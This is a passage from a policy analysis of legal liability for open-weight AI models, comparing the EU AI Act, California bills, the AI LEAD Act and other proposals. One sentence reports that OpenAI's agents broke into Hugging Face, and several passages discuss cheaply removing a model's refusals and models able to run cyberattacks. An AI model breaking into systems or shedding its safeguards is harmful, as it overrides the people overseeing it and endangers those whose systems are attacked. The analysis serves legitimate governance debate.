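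SB 53 has no exception for foreign developers, but California would have to persuade a court that it had authority over the company and then collect the fine abroad. None of the six companies in the Reuters report is Chinese. The federal government has more influence over the chips that Chinese developers need for training. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement may slow the next model, but it doesn't affect models that are already public.

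### Should the law regulate modifiers directly?

The AI Act currently hardly applies to people who modify models. It doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a model's provider, so the European Commission set a threshold in its guidelines. The modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission's FAQ still gave that figure in April 2026. If the modifier doesn't know the original amount and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

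Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation. Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of processor time to remove them from GLM-5.3. If each processor performed 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for a data-center chip, the total was about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of that fallback threshold. A person could remove the refusals from even the most dangerous open model and republish it while staying far below the threshold.

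The threshold is only an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing refusals could cause such a change with very little computing. But the Commission has told developers that it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases, so it seems unlikely to pursue a modifier far below the threshold.

The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. It follows that developers should foresee the effects of many smaller ones, which leaves them with most of the responsibility for predictable changes that take little compute, such as removing refusals.

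A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case the modified model also has systemic risk, and the modifier takes on all the safety duties.

SB 53 is even less likely to cover modifiers. To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself use, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

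*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives reasons for directly regulating developers who modify existing models. Their changes can make a model more capable or undo its safeguards, which can make the rules for the original developer ineffective. The original developer can't predict every change, and if its precautions fail, a regulator with no authority over modifiers can't step in. Governments could require modifiers to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents.

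The main argument against placing duties on people who modify models is that there are too many of them. They range from hobbyists to large corporations all over the world, and most do useful, harmless work. A small clinic that adapts a model to write its appointment letters may know too little about the original model to assess its risks, and could give up if it had to do extensive testing. Enforcement would also fall mostly on identifiable companies, while anonymous users who remove a model's refusals would carry on.

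Williams and colleagues consider two alternatives. Governments could rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary tort law to govern modifiers, which keeps regulation narrow but may not reduce the risk enough. Or they could require the original developers to limit what others can change. That can work for a hosted model, where the provider controls fine-tuning, but De Gregorio points out that developers can't prevent people from modifying weights on their own machines. For open weights, a duty to prevent dangerous modifications would in effect prohibit developers from publishing some models.

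Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers will be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That order is sensible, but the amount of computing used is a poor way to identify those modifiers. A company that spends heavily on computing to teach a model Portuguese could cross the Commission's threshold, while someone who spends $1,200 removing the refusals from a model that can build cyberattacks would not. A test based on what the modification does, and whether the modifier republishes the result, would cover the second modifier but not the first. Regulators would still need the repository's help to find out who uploaded the modified model.

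## Which changes to the law are proposed, and how do they compare?

Most of the proposals would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. Others would protect developers who publish weights, hold users responsible for whatever their models do, or require checks before release. The proposals that would compensate the most victims tend to be hardest on volunteers and small firms. Few of the proposals would affect models that people have already downloaded.

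### Strict liability for published weights

In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) asked Congress to consider making developers strictly liable when criminals misuse model weights that the developers published or failed to protect from theft. Arnold reasoned that lawsuits don't deter people who already know they are breaking the law, while the developer decides who gets the weights and can usually pay damages.

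Arnold, who worked for a research group called the Legal Priorities Project, also warned that such a law could discourage open publication, a major source of innovation. A law that held developers liable only for stolen weights would backfire, because a developer could avoid liability by publishing the weights itself. Arnold therefore suggested letting developers apply for a safe harbor, or applying the rule only to the largest developers. The government could also subsidize secure computing platforms for open-source development.

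Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove that the developer was careless. But it would still have to prove which model the attacker used, which is usually harder.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence law, a company's lawyer can tell its leaders that thorough testing may save the company from bankruptcy after a disaster, because a court may find that it took reasonable care. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, so businesspeople and programmers, who may worry less about risk, have more say in the company's decisions.

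Arnold made a firmer recommendation for a narrower group of harms: attacks on critical infrastructure and injuries from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. That rule would not affect most small models, and a legislature could defend it much more easily than strict liability for every misuse.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue in federal court. As of June 2026, FYI's bill tracker, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, listed cosponsors from both parties but no action after the bill's introduction.

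The bill has no exemption for open or free releases. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, for personal or commercial use, so a teenager injured by a university's free model would have the same claim as one injured by a large company's. A victim usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design. The bill's definition of "design" includes training and testing, so better testing could arguably count as one.

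The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. The retired teacher could claim her stolen savings, and Senator Blackburn could sue over fabricated criminal allegations, if they could prove the rest of their cases. The hospital probably couldn't claim its $5 million, because the bill lets individuals and attorneys general sue but doesn't mention companies.

Developers would be strictly liable for a model that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner," however careful they were. They would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorized it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Open licenses allow people to remove a model's refusals, and every developer can anticipate that some will, so this defense would seldom help.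 The victim would still have to persuade a court that the model was already defective when the developer published it.

The proposal would also let a court hold the "deployer" liable in the developer's place if the developer is bankrupt, outside the court's jurisdiction, or unreachable for some other reason. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates the system, including for personal use. Suppose a clinic in Ohio runs a model from a Chinese start-up that American courts can't reach, and a defect in the model injures a patient. The clinic could owe everything the start-up would have owed, even if the clinic tested the model carefully.

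This would compensate the patient and give businesses a reason to choose developers that can be sued. But it would also apply to someone who installs a free program on a laptop and knows nothing about how the model works. The bill lets deployers recover the money from the developer, though that right is nearly worthless when they are paying only because nobody could reach the developer. Limiting the rule to businesses would keep most of its benefits.

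According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, foreign developers would also have to appoint an agent in the United States to accept lawsuits before deploying their systems there. An agent makes it easier to start a lawsuit but doesn't guarantee that there will be money to collect.

The bill would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier conduct, so it is one of the few proposals that would clearly affect models people have already downloaded. Someone injured in 2027 by a model released in 2025 could sue under it. For these older models, the bill would compensate victims but not prevent harm, because the developer could no longer test the model better before release or withdraw the copies.

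Senator Blackburn's much larger draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026), includes a title with nearly the same headings. It would also repeal Section 230, which shields repositories from most claims over what people upload. Another part would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. That part defines a chatbot as an online service or a "software application," which fits a local chat program better than a file of weights alone. App makers could therefore face a federal duty of care even if they didn't train the model.

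### Reviving the European liability directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have kept liability based on fault but made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to an AI system's harmful output.

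On October 22, 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring such rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

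Kokalari's answer doesn't help victims much, since the AI Act gives them no right to compensation. The charger comparison is also not quite right, because the new product liability directive already treats commercial software much like a charger when it injures someone. The directive leaves narrower gaps, since it doesn't cover money lost to fraud or harm to businesses, and it may not apply when an AI company causes harm while testing a model it hasn't released. Van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development.

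Concern about these gaps extends beyond the left. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's political group, has also spoken about them.

A revived directive would help less with downloaded models, because their developers have little to disclose beyond their tests. A court also can't sensibly presume that a developer's carelessness caused a loss until the victim has shown that the developer's model was involved. For open-weight models, Parliament would do more good by extending compensation to stolen savings than by reviving the directive's 2022 text.

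OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc cites. If the framework covered models with published weights, it would apply to those like GLM-5.3 but not to most models small enough to run on home computers.

### Protecting developers who publish openly

Nobel and colleagues argue that developers of open models should not face stricter liability than developers of closed ones, because that would push companies toward secrecy. Openness already makes a developer easier to sue, because a victim's expert can study published documentation for mistakes, while a closed company can keep its methods secret.

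Their main example of unfair treatment is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They argue that the bill would have made developers responsible for other people's modifications and required monitoring that is impossible once weights are public. They propose holding organizations liable rather than individual contributors, and giving universities and small groups more protection than Meta or Nvidia.

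Holding open and hosted models to the same standard can still lead to different results. A company that publishes its model's weights can't fix mistakes after release, as a company that hosts its model sometimes can, so a careful one would test more beforehand or wait longer. A jury that expects this is asking both developers to take reasonable care in their own circumstances, not discriminating against open models.

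Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would give open developers much less protection. Atkinson used to be a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and now argues that openness shouldn't excuse anyone from the law. He would make an exception only for scientific research, on four conditions:

- The institution is a nonprofit.
- Its main purpose is research, not product development.
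- Everything it releases is for noncommercial use, and anyone who shares a modified version must use the same license terms.
- Only verified researchers get access.

Under the last condition, the weights would no longer be open, because not everyone could download them. Most popular open-weight models would also fail the third condition, because their licenses allow commercial use. Weights can also leak when only verified users have access. Meta initially gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and Arnold notes that it leaked within a week of its announcement.

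Atkinson is mainly concerned with copyright, privacy and broken contracts, so his safe harbor would matter less in an injury case. He would also require repositories to demand full documentation and remove models whose uploaders don't comply. He accepts that his approach could make open development "prohibitively expensive and complex," but he thinks supporters of open development haven't shown that its benefits outweigh its risks. That reverses the usual burden of proof. The developer of a small model that summarizes documents shouldn't have to prove that it's needed, because it creates little danger.

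### Immunity in exchange for openness or audits

Legislators have also proposed immunity for developers who meet certain conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes two such bills. One of them, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, would hold licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, responsible for errors made by the AI they use, and would protect its developer from liability. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and maintain documentation of the model's training data, limits and known failures. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently.

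California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general charter private organizations to audit developers and certify those that pass. A certified developer would have a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The organizations could revoke a certificate, and the attorney general could revoke an organization's charter.

The RISE Act suits some uses of open-weight models. A doctor at a clinic can check a suggested dose, probably has malpractice insurance, and would benefit from better documentation of the model. The developer can't supervise the doctor. But the bill does nothing for a teenager at home, who has no professional to check the model's answers. And if a doctor's malpractice insurance excludes AI, an injured patient could lose a claim against the developer and be left with one against a doctor who can't pay.

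SB 813 suits open-weight models less well. Haykel warns that auditors who need paying clients may compete by being lenient, and that an audit can be out of date within months or even weeks. The developer of a hosted model can at least respond to a failed audit by changing the model for everyone, but copies of an open-weight model keep running after an auditor withdraws its certificate. An audit of the original model is also weak evidence about a version whose refusals somebody has removed.

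Haykel suggests weaker protections, such as a cap on damages. Developers could also be immune from suits by people who chose to use the model, but not from suits by strangers. For open weights, that would preserve the hospital's claim but not the teenager's. A cap seems fairer because it treats both kinds of victim alike, and it still gives developers some certainty about their costs.

### No-fault liability for whoever runs the model

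After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a post on the online forum LessWrong, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposed holding whoever runs a model responsible for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Google would be responsible for what a Chinese model did on its servers, and a private person would be responsible for what DeepSeek did on their computer at home. The rule would cover crimes as well as civil claims.

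The post argues that safety rules work best when the party most able to prevent harm bears all the responsibility. With open weights, the person running the model chooses the version, the filters and what the model can access. A business also couldn't escape liability by switching from Claude to a free model. One commenter adds that a company would have no reason to avoid collecting evidence of danger, since it would be liable whether it knew or not.

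Criminal liability is the weakest part of the proposal. Another commenter compares a model that causes harm to a dog that bites someone, and argues that the owner should pay for the stitches but not be treated as having bitten the victim. A company convicted under such a rule would usually be fined, while a person running a model at home could go to prison for something they neither intended nor foresaw. The author replies that few people run their own models and that the law could be lenient with them. It would be simpler to exempt them from criminal liability.

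Another objection is that if only the person running the model is liable, a company could avoid responsibility for its riskiest model by publishing the weights and letting others run it. The author answers that businesses would then prefer to pay for Claude and let Anthropic bear the risk, and that frontier models are hard to run on a laptop. Businesses with something to lose might well pay for Claude, but fraudsters wouldn't, and models that fit on a gaming PC are already good enough to write scam emails.

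Civil no-fault liability makes more sense for businesses than for home users. Patients can easily find a clinic, and the clinic can insure itself, test the model and charge slightly more for its services. A home user can do little of this.

Some home users will also be victims, and existing law can leave them without compensation. Haykel explains that Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia bar people from recovering anything in a negligence case if they were even 1% at fault. In 33 other states, they recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. A person who runs a model locally makes more decisions than a ChatGPT user does, which gives a developer more mistakes to point to. A legislature could fix this without making anyone strictly liable by reducing compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault,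 as 12 states already do.

### Checks before release

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan published "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI" in the *Wall Street Journal*. He thought then that detailed regulation might be premature, because nobody understood AI safety well and highly dangerous abilities hadn't appeared. He has since changed his mind because such abilities are now emerging, and now argues that governments must require developers to look for dangers before they cause harm.

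His main reason is that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating what AI models can do. Governments depend on those companies to find out, because the companies have most of the experts and information.

Developers of open weights have even less reason to look for flaws, because victims can seldom trace the harm to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. Testing for it costs $2 million, and fixing it costs another $15 million. If the developer releases a flawed model, it does $50 million of damage, but victims can prove only $5 million because the copies run on private computers.

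| | Release without testing | Test and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $0 | $2 million |
| Expected cost of fixing | $0 | $3 million |
| Expected payments to victims | $1 million | $0 |
| Developer's total | $1 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage to everyone | $10 million | $0 |

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm. Suppose testing would cost a developer $5 million and prevent an expected $10 million of damage, but the developer would save $4 million overall by not testing. Courts would then have to award more than five times the proven damage to make testing the cheaper choice. He also suggests extra damages for developers that don't hire independent auditors, and personal liability for directors after a catastrophe.

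He doubts that such penalties would be enough, partly because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company that expects a ruinous judgment may even take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive, since it would lose little more from another disaster if it is going bankrupt anyway. He would therefore have the law require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

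Open weights strengthen this argument, because after release nobody can make the developer fix the model for everybody. The rules could be as light as publishing test results or as heavy as nuclear safety regulation, and it is hard to decide which models need the heavier kind. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), lists several dangers, including models that commit cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that give help with biological or cyber weapons that isn't publicly available. It excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, but a developer couldn't use that exclusion just because another AI model already gives the same answers.

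The best objection to checks before release is that they can protect large companies from competition, since Anthropic can afford months of outside testing that a university group can't. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would address most of this problem by exempting the models that small groups usually publish. Checks also don't compensate people who are harmed, so they can only supplement liability. And a government can't easily impose them on a developer abroad.

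### The dispute over Chinese models

That last problem led to a public argument in the summer of 2026. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that the US government was considering a ban on Chinese AI models. A ban would avoid the difficulty of suing or regulating a developer in China by trying to keep its models away from Americans.

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. Su (2026), in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, an opinion piece in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes the letter's warning that premature restrictions on these models could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas." Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, adds that the companies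 feared driving more users to Chinese systems. This is a fair point about restrictions on American developers, which would leave their Chinese rivals with less competition, but a weaker argument against a ban on Chinese models alone.

The signatories had money at stake. James notes that they included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators and venture funds, and that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Free models help these companies because customers still need somewhere to run them.

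Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter. OpenAI, which sells closed models but also publishes smaller open ones, signed it later, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The split was therefore not simply between companies with open models and companies with closed ones.

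By July 28, Anthropic and Nvidia had both come out against blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Anthropic could have gained from a ban, since it sells only closed models and competes with cheap Chinese ones, and the White House was accusing China of stealing from it. Its opposition to a ban is compatible with its call two months later for governments to test the models that follow GLM-5.3. Anthropic still isn't a neutral party, because mandatory testing would delay its open-weight competitors and add to their expenses.

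A ban on Chinese models looks like a poor defense against crime. Hospitals, banks and cloud companies would generally obey it, and American repositories could remove the models, but a criminal could still download the same weights from a site abroad or keep an existing copy. The ban would also take the models from many of the people least likely to misuse them, such as a security team that uses one to find flaws in its own network. It might be justified if a particular model were dangerous even to people who used it honestly, for instance because it inserted hidden flaws into the software it wrote.

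### Insurance and compensation funds

A legislature could require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as states require of drivers. Gabriel Weil proposes requiring it before companies train or release dangerous systems. An insurer might demand proper testing before agreeing to cover a release, and the policy would pay victims even if the developer went bankrupt.

Insurers would struggle to price mandatory coverage, as with any liability for misuse, and copies of a model could lead to claims for years. If premiums were very high, only the richest companies could publish weights. A mandate for home users would be almost impossible to enforce, because nobody registers a downloaded model. A mandate would work best for businesses such as clinics, which already need licenses. A state could require their policies to cover injuries from AI, closing the gap that the new exclusions have opened.

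A compensation fund goes further, because it doesn't need a defendant. It only has to confirm that the harm happened and falls into a covered category. Haykel points to the American vaccine injury program, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s with money from the industry. He also describes a federal oil spill fund that can pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever caused the spill.

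A fund is the only one of these proposals that could reliably pay the retired teacher, because she wouldn't need to find the sender. But a fund for AI fraud would require her to prove that a model wrote the email, and she probably can't. A fund for all online fraud would make more sense. Her loss is the same whether a person or a model wrote the email, and banks and email companies, which can help prevent fraud, could contribute to it.

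Haykel notes that companies may spend less on safety if a common fund pays for their mistakes. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for the others. Collecting from developers of open-weight models would also be hard, since many earn nothing from a download and some are abroad, so hosted services would probably end up paying for harm from models they compete with. Letting the fund sue careless developers afterward, as the oil spill fund can sue polluters, would reduce these problems but not remove them.

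### How the proposals compare

The answers in this table apply if each proposal becomes law in roughly its current form. "Traced" means the victim can show which model caused the harm.

| Proposal | Pays victims? | Deters careless release? | Reaches foreign developers? | Spares low-risk open research? | Affects copies already downloaded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold's strict liability for misused weights | Yes, if traced | Yes, up to what the developer owns | Only if a court can collect | Only with a safe harbor or size limit | No |
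| AI LEAD Act | Yes, if traced, including lost money | Yes | Partly, through a US agent; users may pay instead | No | Yes, through new lawsuits over old releases |
| Revived EU liability directive | More than now, if traced | Somewhat | Only if a court can collect | Depends on the text | Probably not |
| Equal standards for open and closed developers | No more than now | About as much as now | No | Yes | No |
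| Atkinson's research safe harbor | No more than now | Somewhat | No | Only if access is restricted | No |
| Immunity for disclosure or audits | Less than now from developers | Only if the audits are strict | Only those that opt in | Yes | No |
| No-fault liability for whoever runs the model | Yes, if the user is found and can pay | Hardly | No, but their users pay | Yes for developers, no for users | Yes, whenever someone runs one |
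| Checks before release | No | Yes | Only those that want legal access to the market | Yes, with a threshold based on danger | No |
| Ban on Chinese models | No | Hardly | Yes, but only by excluding them | No, if the research uses Chinese models | Only where users obey |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, up to the policy limit | Yes, if insurers check | Only those that want legal access to the market | Only with an exemption | Yes, if businesses must insure their use |
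| Compensation fund | Yes, even if nobody finds the culprit | No, unless it can sue developers | Hardly | Depends on who pays for it | Yes, it can pay for harm they cause |
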